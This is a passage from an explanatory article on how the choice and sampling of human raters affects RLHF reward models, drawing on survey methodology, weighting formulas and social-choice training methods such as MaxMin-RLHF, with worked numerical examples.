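| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 points | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points | 4 |

The largest gaps are not always the most reliable. For one reward model, a gap of 10.1 points between religions was not statistically significant, because some religious groups in PRISM are very small. If a group supplies only 100 pairs, its agreement rate will often be off by five points by chance, and these errors tend to inflate the gap between the highest and lowest of ten groups. The evidence is stronger for ethnicity, where the gaps were smaller but significant in all nine models.

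Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps may exist because most raters come from a few regions, but they lacked the data to test this. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts. If people in one region asked more questions whose answers were all about equally good, any reward model would agree with them less often. Comparing two of the reward models that share a base model but learned from different preference data comes closer to isolating the effect of the feedback. Their gaps between locations were 8.1 and 5.1 points, which suggests that the choice of data matters, although the two datasets could differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters.

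The researchers also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers with the reward models. Answers in the voice of a non-religious person averaged −6.3, compared with −7.1 for a Muslim and −7.2 for a Buddhist. The scores show that the reward models favour some styles or positions over others, but not how they would score answers written by real Muslims or Buddhists.

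*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) used Pew's polls instead, with seven openly available reward models from 2023. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Yang converted the scores into probabilities. How closely a model matched people overall depended mainly on the model, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was fairly similar across all seven (average correlation 0.67). The order was especially consistent for income groups (0.91) and much less consistent for ethnic groups (0.30).

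The best match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. This is almost the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's models trained on human feedback, so human feedback does not always produce the same profile. The match may also reflect similar scores across answers rather than Southern opinions. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the resulting probabilities are nearly equal and best match whichever group is most divided. In the gun example, equal probabilities had a similarity of 0.75 to a group split 50, 30, 15 and 5, but 0.83 to a group split 40, 30, 20 and 10, although the reward model is no closer to the second group's most common view. Several reward models could therefore produce the same ranking of groups without having learned the same opinions.

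Telling a reward model which group to represent hardly helped it match that group's views. Yang tried three ways of adding a person's characteristics to the question, such as instructing the model to answer as if it had been born female. The changes were statistically significant but small, and most reward models matched the groups better without the added text. Similar prompts worked better in Santurkar and colleagues' study of language models, most of which then matched the chosen group somewhat more closely. But the groups that had been poorly matched before were still matched less well than the others.

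### Training the same models on different people

The most direct evidence comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which the researchers trained separate copies of the same models on ratings from different groups of people. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". To get a wide range of replies, they used a model without safety training and sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

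Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each reply was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful or stereotyped, producing 27,375 ratings. A statistical model then estimated how each participant characteristic affected the ratings when the others stayed the same. The percentages often quoted from the results, such as men finding replies 18 percent less toxic than women did, are differences in odds. If 40 percent of women agreed that a particular reply was toxic, about 35 percent of men would agree. If 40 percent of white participants called a reply emotionally aware, about 49 percent of Black participants would. If 40 percent of liberals did, about 46 percent of conservatives would.

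Most characteristics made no detectable difference. Ali and colleagues estimated 70 effects, and seven were statistically significant, which is more than chance would normally produce. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Neither politics nor ethnicity had a significant effect on judgements of toxicity.

For the training experiment, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the trained models' replies for toxicity and emotional awareness.

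| Groups compared | Difference in ratings | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men's odds of calling a reply toxic were 18% lower | Training on women's ratings gave 3.4 points less toxicity |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives' odds of calling a reply emotionally aware were 27% higher | Training on liberals' ratings gave 5.0 points more emotional awareness |
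| White and Black participants | Black participants' odds of calling a reply emotionally aware were 44% higher | Training on white participants' ratings gave 4.7 points more emotional awareness |

All three differences between the trained models were statistically significant, and each was limited to the quality that participants had rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's did not significantly change emotional awareness, and changing which group rated emotional awareness did not significantly change toxicity.

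Training on the ratings changed the models much more than the choice of which group's ratings to use. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. It also raised emotional awareness by 7 points, almost as much as the 8 points gained by training on emotional awareness ratings. Much of what the models learned may therefore have been a kinder way of replying that most participants liked. This would fit the finding that new raters liked InstructGPT about as much as its original raters did.

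### Did the models learn their teachers' views?

Black and conservative participants found the replies more emotionally aware, but surprisingly, models trained on their ratings scored lower for emotional awareness. This is possible because the training method uses only differences between ratings, so the model can learn which replies a group rates higher but not how generous the group is overall. For example, if one person gives two replies a 2 and a 3, and a more generous person gives them a 3 and a 4, both teach the model to prefer the same reply.

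The lower scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness. If Black participants valued frankness and GPT-4o-mini gave higher scores to expressions of sympathy, a model that had learned perfectly from Black participants would receive a low score. Researchers could test whether the models had learned their teachers' views by asking new Black and white participants to rate replies from both models without knowing which model wrote each reply. If each group preferred the model trained on its own members' ratings, that would be good evidence that the models had learned those views. The published experiment shows that changing the group changed the model, but it does not show that each model suited its own group better.

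Ali and colleagues checked the automatic scores against two human experts, who agreed with the scores 85 percent of the time. But the experts examined only 50 replies, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. More importantly, general agreement does not show that the scoring was equally fair to models trained on different groups.

Other members of the same groups might also not have produced the same differences. Only 138 participants were Black and 208 were conservative. Using seven models makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's design, but all seven learned from the same people and would reflect anything unusual about them. People within each group also disagreed considerably about toxicity, with inter-rater agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

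The participants rated replies from the same pool, but not all the same ones. The 138 Black participants supplied 690 ratings of emotional awareness for a pool of 1,761 replies. If the researchers drew 690 ratings from white participants at random, only about a third of the replies in one set would also appear in the other. A useful control would be to split a single group at random, train a model on each half, and compare the two models. If two random halves of the women differed by three points, the 3.4-point difference between women and men would be very weak evidence of a gender effect.

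Finally, differences between women and men seem most likely to matter for prompts about gender. The gap might be smaller for requests about recipes or tax forms, and prompts about policing or religion might divide people by traits other than gender.

### The effect of the rating method

Some of Ali and colleagues' choices about how to process the ratings had larger effects than the choice of group. Training on the full five-point scale reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 22.5 for a three-point version and 19.8 for a version with only "agree" and "disagree". The researchers created the shorter scales by converting the original ratings, and they dropped every neutral rating from the two-point version, so the comparison measures the effect of losing information. People who had only two options might have answered differently.

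Combining the ratings of each reply made an even greater difference. Each reply had about three raters, and for 85 percent of replies they did not all give the same rating.

| Ratings used for training | Approximate number of toxicity labels | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 5,475 | 24.2 points |
| The average for each reply | 1,761 | 22.9 points |
| The majority's choice | 1,761 | 15.8 points |
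| One person's rating for each reply | 1,761 | 14.6 points |
| Only unanimous ratings | 260 | 3.9 points |

Keeping every rating was 53 percent more effective than using the majority's choice, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data explains part of the difference, especially the poor result for unanimous ratings, but it cannot explain why averages worked so much better than majorities, since both methods leave one label per reply.

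The small number of raters may explain why training on the majority rating did little better than deliberately using one person's. If three people choose 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random, so the model was trained on one randomly chosen person's rating. Averaging would turn the same three ratings into a 3. This uses everyone's judgement but hides the disagreement, and it still performed almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment therefore supports using all the ratings more strongly than it supports preserving disagreement. It also measured success by lower toxicity, which is not the same as giving each group its due influence.

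### Other experiments that vary the teachers

In the Community Alignment simulation, simulated raters who differed more sharply shifted a model strongly only when the answers they rated had been deliberately varied. A null result may therefore mean that the answers gave a group no way to express its views, even if those views were distinctive.

Simulation is less useful for predicting which real groups will benefit. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün used a language model to play 5,000 "villagers" with ages, incomes and education levels based on the US census. They trained a model on all the villagers' preferences and measured how much better its answers suited each villager after training. Age and income made no significant difference, while more educated villagers gained slightly more. But Llama 3 helped generate the preferences, was trained on them and judged the results,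 so the findings describe how Llama 3 portrays educated people. The study also never varied which villagers did the teaching.

Researchers can also change who writes the text a model learns from. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses OpinionGPT, a set of eleven small additions to a language model, each trained on text from one demographic group. The text came from Reddit forums where people ask questions of a particular group, such as Germans or teenagers. The forums differ in subject as well as authorship, because people ask Germans and teenagers different questions. If the German version gave distinctive answers, the cause might be German opinions or just more text about Germany.

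Differences in style also complicate experiments with real people's preferences. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that people consistently preferred models trained on human preferences to models without this training. The trained models' first replies were 71 characters longer on average, and their advantage shrank substantially once the researchers accounted for length. In longer conversations, it is unclear whether people liked a model because it wrote more, or whether it wrote more because people who liked it kept talking. If one group of raters was just more patient with long replies, a model trained on its choices could differ from models trained on other groups' choices without learning any of the group's opinions.

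## How can a sample of teachers stand for a population?

Pollsters describe a whole country from the answers of a few thousand people, and much of what they know applies to raters. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, point out that choosing the better of two chatbot answers looks much like filling in an online questionnaire. But a pollster wants a single figure, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while a developer wants to predict judgements of answers that nobody has rated. The raters of any one pair therefore need not match the population, as long as the raters of the whole dataset do.

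### Choosing the population

Suppose a city's transport authority is training an assistant to answer questions about buses and trams. The target population could be the people who will use the assistant, everyone who travels in the city, or all residents, including those who only live beside a bus route. For a general chatbot, it could be a whole country or all of humanity. Who should count is a moral question, but the developer has to answer it before choosing a sample.

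The choice of population changes the figures that a sample has to match. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a survey of Americans who use AI assistants. Use rises with education and falls with age, so the researchers matched their sample to estimates of who uses AI. Matching it to all adults would have given too much weight to older people and people without degrees.

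A target population of current users excludes people who don't already find the product worth using. If older passengers avoid the transport assistant because its answers are too brief, few of them will be in a sample of users, and training on that sample will probably keep the answers brief. The authority must also decide whether to sample users or conversations, since a person who asks ten questions a day will appear far more often in a sample of conversations.

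Sometimes a narrow population is the right one. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) gives the example of a project that asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. Humanity as a whole is the hardest population to sample, because nobody has a list of all people to draw from, and a study conducted only in English leaves out most of them, however many countries its participants come from.

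### From the population to the pool

A developer can lose people at four stages between the target population and the finished dataset. Some people cannot take part, perhaps because they have no internet access or the platform does not operate in their country. Survey researchers call this a coverage problem. Others could join but do not want to, some fail the screening, and some leave early.

These losses bias the result only if the people who remain judge differently from those who are missing. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter imagine a keen cyclist who volunteers to label photographs of cars blocking bicycle lanes and sees violations where others do not. Suppose cyclists make up 10 percent of a city, and 5 percent of them volunteer, compared with 1 percent of everyone else. If cyclists see a violation in 80 percent of the photographs and other people in 50 percent, the population's average is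 53 percent. But cyclists would make up 36 percent of the volunteers, so the volunteers' average would be 61 percent. Inviting ten times as many people would not reduce this error, because the share of cyclists among the volunteers would stay the same.

The effect of screening depends on what the test measures. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues gave annotators attention tests during a training phase and removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks. A good attention test has only one sensible answer, so it mostly catches people who are not reading. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found three datasets whose creators instead excluded annotators who were inconsistent with the others. Like OpenAI's agreement tests, this can exclude careful people with unusual views.

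The last stage affects how much each person contributes. A questionnaire has a fixed number of questions, but raters often continue until they choose to stop. People who enjoy the work or need the money can therefore supply most of the judgements, even if the list of raters looks balanced.

### Random samples and online panels

The researcher chooses whom to invite to a random sample, whereas people sign themselves up for an opt-in panel. The company running the panel then fills quotas from these volunteers until it has, for example, enough women over 50. The two samples can have the same mix of ages and ethnic groups and still contain very different people.

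In 2021, Pew Research Center compared three random panels with three opt-in samples, each with about 5,000 American adults. The random panels had recruited people by post from a list of nearly all US home addresses. The opt-in samples had quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education. Pew weighted all six samples in the same way and compared them with 28 reliable figures on subjects such as voting, health and work. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

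People selected at random can still decline the invitation. All three random panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who join survey panels are also more likely to vote. The opt-in samples did better on this question. Pew runs one of the random panels, so it had an interest in the result, although it says earlier comparisons by other teams reached the same conclusion.

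Much of the opt-in error seems to have come from untruthful answers. About 0.1 percent of adults had actually received three or four of the government benefits in the survey, but 6 to 9 percent of opt-in respondents said they had. The problem was worst among people who described themselves as Hispanic or aged 18 to 29. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) suggests that many of them were neither, and had clicked whatever seemed likely to qualify them for a paid survey.

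These figures concern facts about people's lives, so they cannot show how far opt-in raters' judgements of chatbots differ from the public's. The type of task also matters. Someone who always clicks "yes" when asked whether comments are toxic makes them look more toxic than they are, but someone who always picks the first of two answers mostly adds noise if the answers are in random order.

Chatbots may make the problem worse. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of survey responses from 13 companies. About 16 percent of the 400 responses from one company were probably machine-written, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 4,800 responses from the other 12. The crowdwork platform Prolific funded the study and built the detector it used.

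Few developers could train a model entirely on a random sample, because many people have no interest in comparing chatbot answers for hours. They could more realistically ask a random sample of a thousand people for 20 comparisons each, and check how well a reward model trained on an ordinary pool predicts their choices.

### Many judgements from few people

Even a perfectly random sample of people says little about a population if it is small, and collecting more judgements from each person hardly helps. The standard correction is the design effect, the factor by which correlation between judgements reduces their value:

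design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per rater, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. The effective sample size is the total number of judgements divided by the design effect. Suppose the transport authority wants to know how often passengers prefer detailed directions to brief ones. If the average is 50 percent, a ρ of 0.1 means that individual raters' rates typically differ from that average by about 16 percentage points.

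| Raters | Judgements each | Total | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 100.9 | 396 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 80,000 | 200.9 | 398 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 80,000 | 100.9 | 793 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 10.9 | 3,670 |

Doubling the number of judgements each of the 40 raters makes adds the equivalent of only two independent judgements, while doubling the number of raters doubles the effective sample size. With 396 effective judgements, the margin of error on a result near 50 percent is about 5 points either way. Treating all 40,000 judgements as independent would give a margin of half a point, which is far too narrow.

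Each further judgement from the same person soon adds little new information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of correlated judgements needed to match a given number of independent ones. If the correlation between one rater's judgements (ρ) is 0.1, 9 judgements from that rater match 5 independent ones, and 81 match 9. No number of judgements from one rater can match 10, so 40 raters can never provide the equivalent of more than 400 independent judgements.

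This calculation applies to a simple average over the population, such as the overall preference for detailed directions, when raters contribute equally and are otherwise independent. It does not apply to the preferences of the 40 raters themselves, about which 40,000 judgements provide a lot of evidence. It also exaggerates the loss for some comparisons within each rater's work. For example, if every rater judges directions for both night and day buses, a rater's general liking for detail cancels out when the authority compares how strongly passengers prefer detail for each. A reward model learns many such patterns at once, and each has its own ρ. More judgements from the same people can therefore greatly improve the model's predictions about those people while adding little evidence about everyone else.

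No one knows the right value of ρ for most feedback data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that researchers have not directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters who share working conditions. In their example, 1,000 raters each give one judgement, and the correlation is 0.1 within groups of 200, which might be vendors with their own training and rules. The effective sample size is then only 48. If ρ within each worker's comparisons were 0.1, Anthropic's dataset, in which some 20 workers made about 80 percent of the comparisons, would be worth at most about 310 independent judgements for estimating a population average.

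Experiments on evaluation data also suggest that relying on small pools of raters leads to overconfidence. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated tests that compare two AI models. For DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one measure when the simulation tracked each rater's behaviour across items.

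AI feedback has the same problem, because repeated judgements by one model are even more alike. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model provided as much information as between one and two independent ratings on the VerifyBench benchmark.

The design effect measures only chance error. In another of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, stressful working conditions affect 20 percent of judgements and, in those cases, make raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. This shifts the average by 3 points, whether there are 40 raters or 40,000.

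### Weighting the pool

If a pool of teachers has the wrong proportions, a developer can correct for this afterwards by post-stratification. The developer weights each judgement by the population share of the teacher's group divided by that group's share of the pool.

Suppose 80 percent of the transport authority's raters are under 50 and 20 percent are older, while passengers are split equally between the two age groups. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger raters and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones. If 30 percent of the younger raters and 60 percent of the older ones prefer detailed directions, the unweighted average is 36 percent. The weighted average is 45 percent, which is correct for passengers if the raters in each age group resemble the passengers of that age.

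Weighting makes the result less precise, because it relies heavily on a few people. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) gives the usual formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 equally informative judgements from 1,000 people, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 640. If 40 raters give 1,000 judgements each, the authority loses precision both from the correlation within each rater's judgements and from the weighting. With the same ρ of 0.1, weighting reduces the effective sample size from 396 to about 254, and eight older raters represent half of the passengers.

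Real populations have many overlapping groups, and a pool may contain only one or two people from some of them. Multilevel regression and post-stratification avoids giving those few people enormous weights. As *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) explains, the method fits a model that predicts judgements from people's characteristics, then averages the predictions using the population's proportions. The model uses data from similar groups to estimate the small ones, which is more stable than direct weighting, but the result depends on whether the groups really are similar.

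### When weights make things worse

Post-stratification assumes that the older people in the pool judge as other older people do. Suppose only half of the older passengers are comfortable doing paid work online, and 60 percent of that half prefer detailed directions, compared with 90 percent of the other half. Then 52.5 percent of all passengers prefer detailed directions. Weighting raises the estimate from 36 to 45 percent, which is closer but still wrongly implies that most passengers do not prefer them.

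If only 10 percent of the other half prefer detailed directions, perhaps because they read them on an old phone with a small screen, the true figure is 32.5 percent. The unweighted estimate of 36 percent is then closer than the weighted one. The raters' ages and answers are the same in both cases, so the authority could not tell from the data which case it was in.

Real surveys have this problem too. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions* cites a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error. Langer Research (2026), a polling firm, lists eight studies as evidence that statistical adjustments do not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

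Weighting cannot help if a group is absent, because there are no judgements to weight. A developer with no raters over 80 could use raters in their seventies as substitutes, but would be assuming that the two groups agree. Weighting can also amplify careless judgements when raters misreport their age or ethnicity. If the people who falsely claim to be young and Hispanic fall into a category with too few raters, their judgements will get extra influence.

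### HUMAINE

HUMAINE is a large application of these methods to chatbots, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a paper at the ICLR machine learning conference. The researchers work for Prolific and used its platform to recruit 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants came from 22 demographic groups, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then compared the models on four qualities and named an overall winner, with ties allowed.

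The study collected 119,890 judgements of 28 models. Since each comparison produced five judgements, this works out at about one comparison per participant, so correlation within each person's work costs very little precision. The researchers then adjusted the results in three steps:

1. A statistical model estimated a baseline score for each language model, and how far each age, ethnic and political group's opinion of it differed from that baseline.
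2. The researchers averaged these differences using each group's share of the population.
3. They scaled the averages and added them to the baseline to get a population score.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. But a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth.

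Some of these changes may mean little, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a tiny difference could move one several places. But chance should also have affected the ethnic and political rankings, so it is a less convincing explanation for why age mattered more. A more serious problem is that participants chose their own topics, as in PRISM, so older and younger people may have been judging different kinds of conversation.

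The population adjustment adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics separately, so it would miss a preference that only young conservatives share. It leaves out education and gender, and it cannot correct for differences between Prolific's members and other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics. Neither country's census records which party people support, so the political weights must depend on another source.

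HUMAINE shows that the choice of judges can change which model looks best. Because it evaluates only finished models, it does not show how training on census-weighted judgements would change a model.

### Using weights in training

A few recent experiments have put population weights into training itself. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this by copying judgements from underrepresented groups. In its simulation, half the population was quick to call a tweet offensive and half was slow to. The unbalanced pool had three raters per tweet from the first group and six from the second, so the method counted each judgement from the first group twice. This produced 12 judgements per tweet, but their effective sample size by Kish's formula was only eight.

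A classifier trained on the balanced data was about as accurate as one trained on a representative pool at predicting what share of people would find a tweet offensive. Training on the unbalanced pool made these predictions worse but hardly affected the classifier's accuracy at giving each tweet a yes-or-no label, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the correction helped only on tweets the raters disagreed about. The researchers also knew exactly which characteristic caused the disagreement, an advantage that real projects lack.

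In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained language models on people's choices from the PRISM dataset. They used sortition, the lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 raters who roughly matched American adults on seven characteristics. One model learned only from this panel, while another learned from all 1,394 raters, each weighted by their chance of selection. In both cases, the number of comparisons a rater had supplied did not affect their total influence.

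The researchers tested the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions and ranked the answers. The panel's model won 61.8 percent of its comparisons with a model trained on everyone's unweighted data, while the weighted model won only 52.0 percent.

This is encouraging, but better representation may not explain the panel's success. Sana and colleagues prove that their weighted objective equals the average over all the panels the lottery could draw. The large gap between the two trained models must therefore come from something else, such as the luck of one draw or the smaller dataset. The panel's model was trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times on average, compared with twice for the unweighted model. The panel's model still came first after the researchers cut its training by more than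 a third. A model trained on 145 raters chosen without quotas would be a useful control, but the main comparison of five models did not include one.

The panel also shows that a sample can meet its quotas without representing its target population. It was supposed to represent American adults, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the study's US group. The quotas covered religion, marital status and employment, but not country.

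### Prompts need sampling too

Raters judge answers to particular prompts, so a developer who wants to know what passengers prefer needs a good sample of their questions as well. If every rater judges every prompt, the effective sample size for the average preference is roughly

1 / (ρ₁/R + ρ₂/Q + (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)/N)

Here R is the number of raters, Q is the number of prompts, N is the total number of judgements, ρ₁ is the correlation between judgements by the same rater, and ρ₂ is the correlation between judgements on the same prompt. Suppose 40 raters each judge ten pairs of answers to each of 100 prompts, with ρ₁ = 0.1 and ρ₂ = 0.2. The 40,000 judgements then carry as much information as about 221 independent ones. Doubling the number of raters raises this to about 307, and doubling the number of prompts as well raises it to about 444.

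Researchers disagree about how to divide a fixed budget between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many documents once gave more stable rankings of AI systems than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that fewer items with as many as 100 responses each could make comparisons between two models more reproducible. They can both be right, because the best division depends on whether judgements vary more between items or between people. Going to either extreme is risky. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms* describes a project that collected toxicity labels from 641 people for only 15 examples, which works well for studying those examples but not for studying toxicity in general.

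A developer can also weight prompts. In HUMAINE, participants sought information in 71.5 percent of conversations and asked for technical help in only 2.4 percent. If 24 percent of a developer's users ask for technical help, the developer could give those conversations ten times their original share. But this would reduce the effective sample size by about two thirds, and the developer would still know nothing about kinds of request that no participant made.

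Important prompts may rarely appear in ordinary conversation. HUMAINE's participants called 65 percent of comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, and Petrova and colleagues suggest that the conversations seldom tested these qualities. A developer can collect more of these rare prompts and give them less weight when estimating everyday satisfaction. For the transport assistant, that might mean asking raters to judge many answers about a fire on a tram, even though passengers almost never ask about one.

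## Can training methods keep disagreement instead of averaging it away?

Standard RLHF combines people's preferences using the Borda count, a rule that few developers chose on purpose. Several newer methods make the rule explicit, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of their links to social choice theory are not yet settled practice. These methods differ in the information they require about the raters and in how they handle the same disagreement.

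Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her brother has asked for a third loan. Answer A advises her to refuse, and answer B advises her to lend him the money. Seventy percent of people value A at 5 and B at 0. The other 30 percent feel strongly that family comes first, and value B at 15 and A at 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, nearly everyone picks the answer they prefer, so A wins about 70 percent of comparisons. The table shows what the chatbot would do under each approach if training learned these values correctly and used only a weak penalty for leaving the starting policy.

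| Approach | The chatbot's answer | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | Almost always A | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Highest average reward | Almost always B | 0 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off group | A 75%, B 25% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Jury with 7 of 12 seats for the minority | B | 0 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Ensemble, sampled at random | A 70%, B 30% | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
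| A personal model for each user | Whichever the user prefers | 5 | 15 | 8 |

### Finding the best average

If a single policy has to serve everyone, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that it should maximise

average over people of r(x, y; u) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y; u) is the reward that a person of type u gets from answer y to prompt x. Their argument starts from the fact that comparisons reveal only the gaps between scores. Adding 20 to both of the majority's scores would change none of its choices, so a sensible rule for combining the groups should rank A and B the same way before and after. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum passes this test. Counting each person equally turns the sum into an average. Shirali and colleagues accept that the weights are a social choice, and that a policymaker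 might count disadvantaged people more.

Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal this average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had already shown. The least a developer needs is pairs of judgements known to come from the same person, who can otherwise stay anonymous. Such pairs show how much people vary, which allows a correction to the usual formula:

share who pick A ≈ σ(g) + ½ · σ″(g) · V

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, g is the average gap between A and B, V is the variance of that gap across people, and σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Standard training leaves out the second term. The correction is an approximation for modest disagreement, and it fails badly on the loan prompt, where the average gap is −1 and the variance is 84. The formula gives a share of about 4 there, although a share cannot exceed 1.

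One exact method has people of every type judge every pair and learns only from the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose ten people judge the loan answers, seven from the majority and three from the minority. The odds of all ten picking A, compared with all ten picking B, depend on the sum of their gaps, which is 7 × 5 − 3 × 15 = −10. This is ten times the average gap, so unanimous verdicts would correctly favour B. But these ten people would be unanimous only about once in 1.7 quadrillion attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of people, no training objective of this kind can both reliably find the best policy and use the pairs that people disagree about.

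The researchers tested the exact method on three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. A standard reward model matched the true average on 89.6 percent of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels matched it on 93.9 percent. But to get those labels, the researchers redrew the simulated judgements for each pair until all three types agreed, which nobody can do with real raters.

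A more practical option is to train a reward model for each type, average the scores and relabel the comparisons to match. The developer has to know the types and pay for several models. Strong preferences are also hard to measure from a one-sided choice, so the program has to infer the size of the gap from closer choices. If it estimated the minority's gap at 10 instead of 15, the average would favour A.

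### Protecting the worst-off group

The highest average can leave one group with nothing. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead follow the egalitarian principle that a society should raise the welfare of whoever has least. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares the choice between these aims to the classical divide between utilitarianism and the protection of minorities. The MaxMin objective is to find the policy that maximises

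(lowest average reward of any group) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The method requires a record of which judgements came from the same rater, but not group labels. The developer also has to choose the number of groups.

1. The program starts with one reward model per group.
2. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. It refits each model to its own raters' judgements, then repeats the second and third steps until the groups settle.
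4. It finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, moves the policy towards that group's preferences, and repeats.

On the loan prompt, the MaxMin objective gives A 75 percent of the time, because any change would leave one group worse off than 3.75. The minority does much worse than under the policy with the highest average. This can happen because the worst-off group is not always the smallest. *MPO* (2025) shows that the MaxMin objective amounts to a weighted average with the least favourable weights. Here the majority gets a weight of 75 percent, more than its share of the population.

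Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on users simulated by GPT-4. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, a single reward model predicted 71.6 percent of the majority's choices but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. In one dataset, the policy trained on this unequal data beat the original model 55.1 percent of the time by the majority's standard and 45.1 percent by the minority's. The MaxMin policy beat the original model 57.5 percent of the time by the majority's standard and 60 percent by the minority's.

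But MaxMin seems to have learned from two equal groups. A single reward model trained on equal groups had win rates of 56 and 52 percent, so nearly half of the minority's improvement may have come from balancing the data. The evaluation also used only 50 prompts, so each win rate could easily be ten points off.

Unequal groups are a real difficulty for MaxMin, because it learns each group's reward from that group's judgements alone. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that a minority had to supply about 20 percent of the data before it was served roughly as well as the majority. Their method describes each group's reward by

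θᵤ = B · wᵤ

Here θᵤ is group u's reward weights, B describes a few traits that any group might value, and wᵤ is how much group u values each trait. The program learns B from everyone, so it needs a small group's judgements only to estimate the few numbers in wᵤ. It then maximises the lowest group reward as before, after subtracting an allowance for uncertainty.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks: film reviews, mathematics and single-turn dialogue. The first two used simulated preferences. In film reviews, everyone liked brevity but only the minority cared about a positive tone. In mathematics, everyone wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted them short and the minority wanted them explained step by step. The table gives the minority's average score on these two tasks.

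| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
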